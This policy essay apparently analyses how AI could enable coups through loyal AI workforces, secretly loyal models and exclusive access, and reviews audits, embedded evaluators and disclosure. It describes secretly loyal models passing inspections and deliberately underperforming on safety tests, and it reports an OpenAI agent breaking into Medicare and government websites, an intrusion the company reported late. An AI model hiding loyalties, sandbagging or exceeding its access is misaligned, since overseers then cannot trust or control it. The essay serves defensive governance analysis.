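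AI systems could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when they were bought. Forethought imagines a country that replaces soldiers with robots during a dangerous dispute with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders. In the rush, nobody decides which takes priority. If he later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

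More careful instructions would help, but they are hard to write. A robot soldier that refuses every doubtful order is not very useful, and in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about which orders are legal.

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay from the autumn of 2026, gives a reason to doubt that rulers can escape their dependence on people this way. Dictators have often appointed mediocre officials because capable ones are more dangerous rivals, and AI seems to offer them competent servants with no ambitions. But they would still need engineers to maintain and retrain the systems, and they can't judge the engineers' work. The engineers could delay a warning or change which threats the system reports without anyone in the palace noticing. The essay calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected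 emperors and sometimes abandoned them for a rival.

Russia already treats computer specialists as hard to replace. When they began leaving after February 2022, the government offered them deferments from military service and subsidised mortgages. Most autocracies also can't build frontier models, so they would have to rent them from foreign companies, whose governments could cut off access.

This is a good objection to the idea that a ruler could soon govern alone, but it should reassure the public less. Fifty engineers are easier to bribe or threaten than fifty thousand soldiers, and an engineer with secret control of the system could become the next ruler. The objection would also no longer hold if AI systems became able to maintain themselves.

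### Secret loyalties

A holder who can't get openly loyal AI systems accepted might hide the loyalty. Forethought compares a secretly loyal AI to a spy because it appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. A foreign government or a senior employee could be responsible, but Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the most likely culprit.

In the scenario that worries them most, the company's AI systems can replace its engineers. The chief executive orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation makes its successors loyal to him too. Some of the successors design or run military equipment. The army inspects what it buys, but the loyalty was built into an earlier generation years before, and the systems can pass the inspection without revealing it.

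This requires somebody to build in the loyalty without any colleague noticing, which is very hard while hundreds of people work on a model but becomes easier once AI does the work. Auditors also have to miss the loyalty. Forethought accepts that detection methods will improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or may not see the training data.

### Exclusive access

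The third risk factor is that a few people have far better AI than anyone else. This factor requires less than the other two, because these people wouldn't have to persuade the government or the army to deploy anything. If everyone had the same abilities, different groups could hold one another in check.

Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the best AI models. The number of leading developers may shrink because training costs are rising, a government may merge the companies, or the first developer to automate AI research may get far ahead of the others. Access may also narrow within each developer, because many employees now need the best models to do their jobs but won't once AI does the research. A company may also keep a dangerous model from its staff for safety reasons, while its chief executive demands unrestricted use.

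Restricting access to a hacking model keeps it away from criminals, but also from people who might want to find out what the company's leaders are doing with it. Defenders of restricted access seldom take this drawback into account.

With such an advantage, a small group could hack into military robots, or design and build its own weapons in secret. It could also use AI to plan an ordinary coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Coups often succeed by convincing people that they already have. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could tell all of them at once that the rest of the army supported the new government.

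### How the three reinforce one another

Each risk factor makes the others easier to bring about. Openly loyal AI engineers can build secret loyalties into later systems. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI strategist can ask it how to get loyal robots into the army. Secretly loyal systems can create exclusive access if they help their master fully and do slightly worse work for everyone else. They could also deliberately do badly in safety tests so that outsiders underestimate them.

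Forethought says its argument holds even if there is more than one leading developer, though the risk would be much higher with only one. The argument also doesn't depend on AI systems reliably doing what people want, because a leader might stage a coup with systems that only seem obedient, and then lose power to them. However, all three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the models of early 2025, when the report appeared.

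The table sets out the main assumptions beside the position in late 2026:

| Risk factor | What it needs | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce loyal to one leader | AI able to replace most soldiers or officials, in wide use, that puts a leader's orders above the law | Governments have plans to automate offices, but no army can do without soldiers |
| Secret loyalties | A hidden loyalty that colleagues and auditors miss, in systems that governments or armies use | Researchers have produced them in small models |
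| Exclusive access | AI far better than human experts at skills useful in a coup, with rivals well behind | A few companies have very strong hacking models, but they are close together |

In 2025, a Russian minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. These announcements show what some rulers want, but a ministry that actually ran without people would be stronger evidence that AI can replace officials.

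*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) showed that small research models can be given hidden loyalties and that outside tests mostly miss them. A loyalty that guides a large system through years of ordinary work would be far harder to create, and there is no public evidence of one.

Automated AI research matters to all three factors, and it had not fully arrived. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, spoke in November of future models that could automate AI research. It may arrive soon. Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that an out-of-control swarm of AI models might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. AI systems able to do that on their own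 could presumably also do it for a person they obeyed, so if he is right about the date, Forethought's scenarios could also happen as early as 2027.

### What Mythos changed

Mythos Preview brought hacking, one of the required skills, much closer. A small group that could break into many networks at once might cause chaos at a decisive moment, such as the night of a disputed election, with fewer accomplices than before. But chaos by itself would not give the group control. The hacking route to a coup ends with the plotters commanding robots that have replaced much of the army, and no such robots existed. AISI had also tested the model only on networks that nobody was defending.

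Some people see Anthropic's power to choose as the more important change. A private company decided whose systems needed protection first, and no law governed its choice. It appears to have chosen sensibly, but another company might not. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this could become more serious because people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, as software makers already do. If one company's systems became much better than everyone else's, the police and the army might depend on that company for protection, even against the company itself.

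Cotra wrote in June that the leading companies were very close in ability. OpenAI roughly matched Mythos Preview within weeks, so Mythos Preview is a poor example of lasting exclusive access. She worries that if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will matter much more.

A government can also put pressure on companies by controlling access to their models. In June, US export controls made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls came after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on one of the models, and they lasted until the end of the month. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that such restrictions may serve as political leverage over companies, so they need scrutiny for their effects on democracy as well as safety. Whatever the motive, the episode suggests that the US government is a more powerful holder than Anthropic,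 because it could make the company withdraw its best products within days.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue instead that policymakers should worry less exclusively about misuse and more about losing control of such models. The two concerns overlap. A company that can't control its model is dangerous even if all its employees are honest, and watching its executives won't be enough to reveal that danger.

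### Is concentration necessary, and could it be tolerable?

Some people accept concentrated power because they expect the alternative to be worse. They point to weapons that cost far less to use than to defend against. A country that has prepared for one pandemic may fail against two released together. An attacker facing missile defences can build more missiles, or send a bomb to a port in a shipping container.

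According to this argument, if AI makes several such weapons cheap, a society can't prepare for all of them, so it has to keep them from spreading. The longer it waits, the cheaper AI training becomes and the more people it has to watch. The first states to obtain extremely capable AI, probably the United States and China, should therefore use their lead to stop everyone else from acquiring the dangerous abilities.

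That would leave the rest of humanity at the mercy of two governments, or of a few people within them. Defenders of the idea think this might be acceptable. Once nobody else could build the weapons, the rulers could let harmless AI spread freely. AI might also create so much wealth that everybody would have a good life even if only some of the rulers cared about other people, and only slightly.

Rulers may care a little about other people's welfare but much more about punishing enemies or imposing a religion. Past rulers with such aims still had to keep their soldiers fed and their allies content. Forethought warns that a ruler with loyal AI could eventually replace even the people who helped him take power, and that such a concentration of power could lead to atrocities. Nobody can predict from the first rulers' character what their successors will be like.

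Two governments that shared a monopoly would still be a danger to each other. If attack beats defence, each has a reason to strike first, which is the situation Bostrom fears among a few powerful states. They might deter each other, as nuclear powers have so far, but one might also gain a decisive advantage.

If anyone could make a weapon that destroys a city, a harsh government that prevented it might be better than no effective government. That justifies controlling the weapon, but not giving the same few people exclusive use of AI that plans political campaigns or audits software. Several institutions can also share control of the weapon, so that no single person can use it.

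### One Western project or several

The same dispute arises over a US congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Such a project might merge the Western companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can.

One advantage of a single project would be less racing. A company that fears its competitors may cut back on safety testing to release a model first, but a single project would have no Western competitors. If merging the companies' computers also gave the United States a larger lead over China, the project could pause at a dangerous moment without falling behind.

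Security is the other main argument. A thief needs to steal the parameters from only one developer, so several developers are only as secure as the weakest. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three projects has a 10 per cent chance of losing its model to thieves in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

A single project would be safer from theft than several as long as its own risk of theft stayed below 27 per cent. It would probably be better protected than a private company, but it would be a much more attractive target. Those who favour several projects reply that the government could secure a handful of companies to a high standard, and that a huge national project might employ as many people who could leak its secrets.

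Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to doubt some of the benefits of merging Western AGI projects. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models. If politicians had justified the merged project as a way to beat China, pausing it might be politically impossible. Competition can also help safety, because rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's mistakes.

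The main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power to an extreme degree. It would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would probably work closely with the president, which would leave fewer independent institutions. If it built secret loyalties into its models, nobody outside would have comparable systems to help find them. Every ministry and military unit that relied on those models would also have the same hidden weakness.

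A government could try to design a project that avoids these problems, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians. But a president might be able to repeal such rules, so they may be a less reliable check than competitors that exist whether or not a president wants them to.

Critics answer that the public could wait a few years for the best AI, as it has for other technologies, and that preventing the spread of world-ending weapons is worth the delay. Others reply that a few years may be long enough for those who already have the best AI to seize power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that after very rapid progress, the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next for the whole world. Whether to hand power back would be up to the project.

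The 2024 note concludes that the effects of merging are very uncertain, but that it would probably do more harm than good. Even *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers, accepts that a single project might be the best option available, because many developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. People mostly disagree about whether theft or abuse is more likely, and nobody has reliable numbers for either.

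### An illustrative comparison

Invented numbers can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose that three holders each have a 0.5 per cent chance of gravely abusing their power in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)³ ≈ 1.5%

Now suppose that a million people have a dangerous capability, that each has a one in a million chance of trying to cause a catastrophe in a given year, and that defences let 1 per cent of attempts through. The many-actors formula gives:

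1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1.0%

On these figures the holders are the larger risk. If defences let 5 per cent of attempts through, the risk from the many rises to about 4.9 per cent and the ranking reverses. The two risks are equal when about 1.5 per cent get through. The table changes one input at a time:

| Change | Yearly risk from the holders | Yearly risk from the many |
|---|---|---|
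| None | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Defences let 5% of attempts through | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Ten million people have the capability | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| One person in ten million tries each year | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Each holder's chance of abuse is 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Each holder's chance of abuse is 2% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| There is one holder instead of three | 0.5% | 1.0% |

These changes are all well within the uncertainty, so the calculation can't show which danger is greater, only that better defences can change which one deserves more attention. For example, a country that has repaired its software and cleaned its air has more reason to worry about the few who hold dangerous capabilities.

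The last row is misleading in one respect, because the number of holders affects how each behaves. Three rivals can expose and resist one another, but a single holder has nobody of equal strength to fear. If losing its rivals tripled a holder's chance of grave abuse, one holder would be as dangerous as three. Having fewer people to watch is therefore not enough to justify a single project.

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, offers an actual estimate for an extreme outcome. The author puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, that would be about 0.35 per cent a year, though most of the danger would presumably come around the time superintelligence arrives. The figure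 rests largely on the author's own intuitions.

Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government, and the routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent. A company has to get past its own government, which may see the danger coming and can use the police to stop it. Forethought pays more attention to company executives, because AI might let them conceal what they have built until it is too late. Anyone monitoring the holders should probably spend at least as much effort on presidents and ministers as on companies.

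### Harm that lasts

The table gives every catastrophe equal weight, but their size and duration may matter more than their yearly probability. In the version where the many are the larger risk, the risk is 4.9 per cent from the many and 1.5 per cent from the few. Suppose that a successful attack and a seizure of power do equal harm per year, and that the effects of the attack last ten years. The seizure of power then does more expected harm if its effects last more than about 33 years.

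A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power could last much longer than one without it. Dictators die, quarrel with their generals and lose touch with the public, which has given their subjects chances to end their rule. Loyal AI systems might take those chances away and keep pursuing a ruler's aims after his death. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a definition by Stead and Hobbs in which extreme concentration of power has three parts: a group acquires power, everyone else loses it, and the arrangement becomes entrenched. If it does not become entrenched, people may still regain power.

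The risk of permanent harm isn't always a reason to oppose control by a few, though. An engineered disease that killed everyone would also be permanent, and worse than any dictatorship. And a holder's abuse may be grave but temporary, such as a rigged election that a court later overturns. If only one abuse in ten became permanent, the yearly chance of a permanent one would fall to about 0.15 per cent, which is still about 7 per cent over fifty years.

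### How experts rank the two dangers

Specialists rate the two dangers similarly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democratic institutions.

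| Measure | Weapons and cyberattacks | Centralisation of power |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, with no new precautions | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| The same, with practical precautions | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who put it among their three greatest concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

Weapons and cyberattacks score slightly higher than centralisation on all three measures, but the difference is too small to rank them with confidence. The plausible range for the first figure is 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for centralisation. The figures are also averages of people's beliefs, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

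The categories don't quite match the two dangers either. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes those of governments, so some of that 21 per cent concerns danger from the few holders. Centralisation of power includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which covers much more than a coup and can be much less serious.

The survey may also understate how bad entrenched authoritarian rule would be. Its scale put such rule, or global democratic collapse, on the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that entrenched authoritarian rule might belong closer to a hundred million deaths. An expert who agreed could have given the two risks the same probability and still thought centralisation far more important.

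## How the holders can be checked

To check a holder, an outsider has to know which dangerous capabilities the holder has, see how the holder uses them, judge whether that use is dangerous, and have the power to intervene. If any one of these steps fails, the check fails.

| Step | Who can do it | What they need | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what the holder has | Government testers, auditors | Results for unreleased models and records of computing use | The company reports late, or only on models it sells |
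| See how the holder uses it | Evaluators inside the company, employees | Logs, training records and private conversations with staff | The company chooses what to show |
| Judge the danger | Specialists in AI and security | The model's parameters and training data, good tools and enough time | There are too few specialists, or their own AI is much weaker |
| Intervene | Regulators, courts, legislators, large customers | Legal authority or a strong contract | The findings go to people who can't or won't act |

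Suppose that a company misuses a model. Outsiders have a 90 per cent chance of knowing what the model can do, a 70 per cent chance of then seeing the misuse, an 80 per cent chance of recognising it and a 20 per cent chance of being able to stop it. The chance that they stop it is:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 10%

If outsiders could see everything the company did, the chance would rise only to 14 per cent. If they had a 60 per cent chance of being able to intervene, it would rise to 30 per cent. The steps aren't fully independent, since a shocking discovery can lead a legislature to act. But most of the new arrangements of 2026 helped outsiders see more, and few gave anyone more power to intervene.

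### What OpenAI reported, and when

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, the company published its own protocol for reporting incidents, along with a list of incidents that did not include the Medicare case.

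A strict reporting deadline would have shortened the wait between August and September, but it wouldn't have helped in the weeks before that, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. The company also failed to notice that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found those intrusions.

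A company may need time to establish what happened before it alarms a foreign government. But if the company decides when it is sure enough to report, it has a reason to delay by investigating further, and the victim won't know to look for damage in the meantime. Self-reporting is useful provided that somebody outside the company is also looking for incidents.

### Disclosure of abilities and computing power

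Forethought recommends that AI companies disclose what their models can do, including models that only their own staff use. It also recommends disclosing who uses the models, for what, and with how much computing power. Computing records could help reveal a secret project to design weapons or retrain a model, because such a project would use a lot of chips. If a company could account for only 90 per cent of its computing, an auditor would know to ask about the rest.

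Some of this information would help criminals or competitors. Forethought suggests sharing it with a limited group instead of the public. The group would include officials, expert bodies, many of the company's employees, and legislators from all the major parties. Auditors would check that the information was accurate and that the company had good reasons for removing anything from the public version.

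Anthropic's August report shows why someone should compare the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

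The public statement made a threshold look further away than it was, though it wasn't false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This matters for the risk of a coup because automated AI research could make all of Forethought's risk factors worse.

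Governments learn about some models early through testing agreements. OpenAI's agreements with the American and British testing bodies are voluntary (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. Its experts at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but they later combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. Testers given only a few days before a release might have stopped at the first conclusion.

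### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive AI, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on how a company supervises its models, and testing the model alone reveals little about that. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

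On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices. They have company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The restriction on customer data is reasonable, but it presumably also keeps the evaluators from seeing how a government agency uses a model it has bought.

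Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised on 12 September that his company would match Anthropic's plan. OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls well short of Altman's promise. The terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
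|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, over four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
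| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, over six weeks | Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The restriction on Transluce is also serious, because a leader who wanted to misuse AI would probably start with a model that nobody outside the company could use.

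Conversations with staff are another weak point. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI if anyone else approaches it. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complains in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

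These terms are still better than those outsiders had a few months earlier. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account. The new rules at least let Apollo Research tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. If the company refuses often, the public will know that information is missing but won't know what it is.

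*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a safety rule, because publishing that does not help attackers.

### Findings without the evidence

Redactions can remove much of the evidence from an outside review. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic and interviewing its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

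Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

He has a point, because a recipe for faster AI research is itself a dangerous capability. But the argument also serves Anthropic's interests, and readers can't tell how much of the missing material it applies to. A government testing body could read the full version and publish only its judgement of the redactions. Competitors would learn nothing from this, and the public would no longer have to rely on the company and an evaluator it had chosen.

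### Too few people, and whose money

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, says that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish its findings.

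Outside reviewers are also heavily outnumbered. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and still leave important things unread. But small teams can find a lot if they choose a narrow question. METR's *Updates* describe how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, a two-person team also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring systems. So six people can probably tell whether a particular safeguard works, but not whether the company as a whole is behaving well.

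Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it free use of their models. Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, has much closer ties to the company. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Its evaluations may be honest, but it has more to lose from a damning report than METR does.

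The companies also choose their evaluators and can presumably decline to invite a critical one back, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. If all frontier developers had to pay a levy into a fund that assigned the evaluators, much of that pressure would be removed.

Giving outsiders more access also creates risks. Attackers stole a key that METR used for public AI models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality so that few of its staff can leak the most sensitive material. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet under reduced safeguards during hacking tests by two outside partners. An evaluator with a dangerous model needs security about as good as the developer's, which small nonprofits may struggle to afford.

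### Looking for secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty may pass ordinary tests, so auditors also have to look at how the company made it. Forethought wants them to examine the model's internal workings, the training data, the code that produced it and the record of who changed that code. If a company refuses to give outsiders that much access, an internal team could do the full audit and outsiders could do a more limited one. This arrangement is a poor substitute for a full outside audit when the suspect is the head of the company.

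A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, on which Forethought builds, suggests that deeper access to a model makes a hidden objective easier to find. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Lamerton and Roger similarly found that outside tests mostly miss secret loyalties in small models. The hidden objective in the 2025 experiment wasn't loyalty to a person, though, and four teams are a very small sample.

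How reassuring a clean audit is depends on how often audits catch a loyalty that is there. Suppose that one model in a hundred has a secret loyalty and that audits never raise false alarms. If an audit catches half of the loyalties, the chance that a model has one after passing is:

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99) ≈ 0.5%

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a hidden loyalty. If an audit that catches half of such loyalties finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. If the audit catches 90 per cent of them, it falls to about 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows the detection rate for large models, so companies should let independent teams practise on models in which researchers have planted loyalties, and publish how many the teams find.

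Companies can also make a loyalty harder to insert by splitting development among teams, so that no one controls every stage, and by having several people review each change to the code. As soon as training ends, they can also take a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its parameters, and store copies in several places. If somebody later alters the model, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored copies. This check won't detect a loyalty that was already there when training ended.

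Most companies design their security to stop spies and thieves. Forethought stresses that security for dangerous AI capabilities also has to work against the company's most senior executives. An engineer who can refuse to give the chief executive a password is an important safeguard, and the company needs rules that protect her job when she refuses.

### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a danger long before outsiders do. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff warned managers months before the Hugging Face incident that the company wasn't adequately monitoring new models during tests. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If one of those employees could safely have told a regulator, somebody might have intervened in time.

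California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Such laws help people who report to the authorities, but they may not protect someone who speaks too openly to an evaluator. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The company's apparent reason was that they had shared information improperly while working with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were fair, the researchers' former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell the evaluators who have now arrived.

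This protection will weaken if AI systems replace the employees. Forethought suggests that the systems could alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup. OpenAI, however, instructed its models not to blow the whistle on their own initiative in the 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how they should behave. False alarms are one reason for caution. If a company's models handled a billion conversations a day and wrongly reported one in a million, they would send a thousand false reports every day. It would be more practical to collect alerts only from the few places where a coup might start, such as AI research and military work, and to have people from several institutions read them.

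### Several suppliers

A government can protect itself by buying AI systems from several companies. Suppose that each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. If an army buys all its systems from one supplier, there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole force is compromised. If it buys equally from three, the chance that at least one supplier is disloyal rises to about 14 per cent, but the chance that two or more are disloyal is only about 0.7 per cent:

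3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

An army that divides its systems among three suppliers is more likely to have a disloyal unit, but much less likely to be unable to resist it. Whether this is safer overall depends on how much damage a third of the force could do. Coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions, so the army would also have to make sure that no single supplier provides all the systems guarding the capital.

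The calculation assumes that the suppliers are independent. Forethought warns that three arms manufacturers might all use the same company's AI to design and run their weapons, and that company could then compromise all three. Buyers therefore have to ask which AI models their suppliers use. Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI system's judgement.

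An army should divide command as well. Each officer could control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would still need human subordinates to command a large force. Or the army could require several people to approve any major order. Both methods would slow an army down in a real war, and its leaders would come under pressure to abandon them.

### Sharing dangerous abilities with rivals and watchdogs

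To prevent exclusive access, Forethought would have different groups share different abilities:

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Military research | Very few, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | The company's employees and its auditors |
| Political and strategic planning | The public where possible, and otherwise auditors and representatives of all political parties and of foreign governments |

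Giving several independent institutions access to a dangerous capability would keep most of the benefit of restricting it. Sharing a hacking model among ten institutions adds little to the danger from criminals, but makes it much harder for any one of them to surprise the others. Forethought also wants several parties to monitor defensive users, because someone assigned to repair a flaw could quietly exploit it instead.

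Project Glasswing already gives Mythos Preview to some of Anthropic's strongest competitors, including Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic can end their access. A watchdog needs access that the holder can't withdraw. A law, a long contract or a copy of the model on a government's own secure computers could provide it. A copy is the most reliable of these, but it also creates another place from which the model could be stolen.

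### Rules inside the model

Developers can also train a model to refuse. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, tells them not to assist "illegitimate concentrations of power", even if Anthropic asks. It says a model should refuse just as some soldiers or officials would have. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". This phrase addresses a coup less directly than the constitution does, but it would also cover lesser abuses such as discouraging people from voting.

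Forethought also recommends that models obey the law, and that models doing AI research refuse to help anyone evade a company's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. The second rule is necessary because inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

Refusals work best against a request that is plainly part of a coup. A skilled plotter could divide the work into tasks that look ordinary, and some of them, such as lobbying or searching for software flaws, are ordinary. Forethought therefore wants companies to review records of many sessions together with information about who the user is. In a constitutional crisis, the model may also have to decide which of two rival governments is lawful, based on what each tells it.

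A company that holds dangerous AI capabilities also writes the rules its models follow. A chief executive who controls training could order a version without those rules, and companies already make models with reduced safeguards for research. Forethought replies that many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so a rule that takes effort to remove would stop some of them. Removing it would also require help from colleagues or AI systems, and some might refuse. This seems right, but it depends on someone outside the company being able to compare the published rules with the model the company actually uses.

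### Who can make a company change

On 29 September, the heads of several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord encourages each company to set up internal controls during training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg said this committee is the company's own board of directors. Görgen notes that no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. The accord is "morally binding". The Speaker of the House of Representatives spoke of consequences for anyone who breaks it but didn't say what they would be.

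The reports could still matter at some companies, because a board that learns of a serious danger can dismiss the chief executive. At Meta, though, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and can replace the directors. The accord may already have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI described its new evaluators as part of its commitments under the accord.

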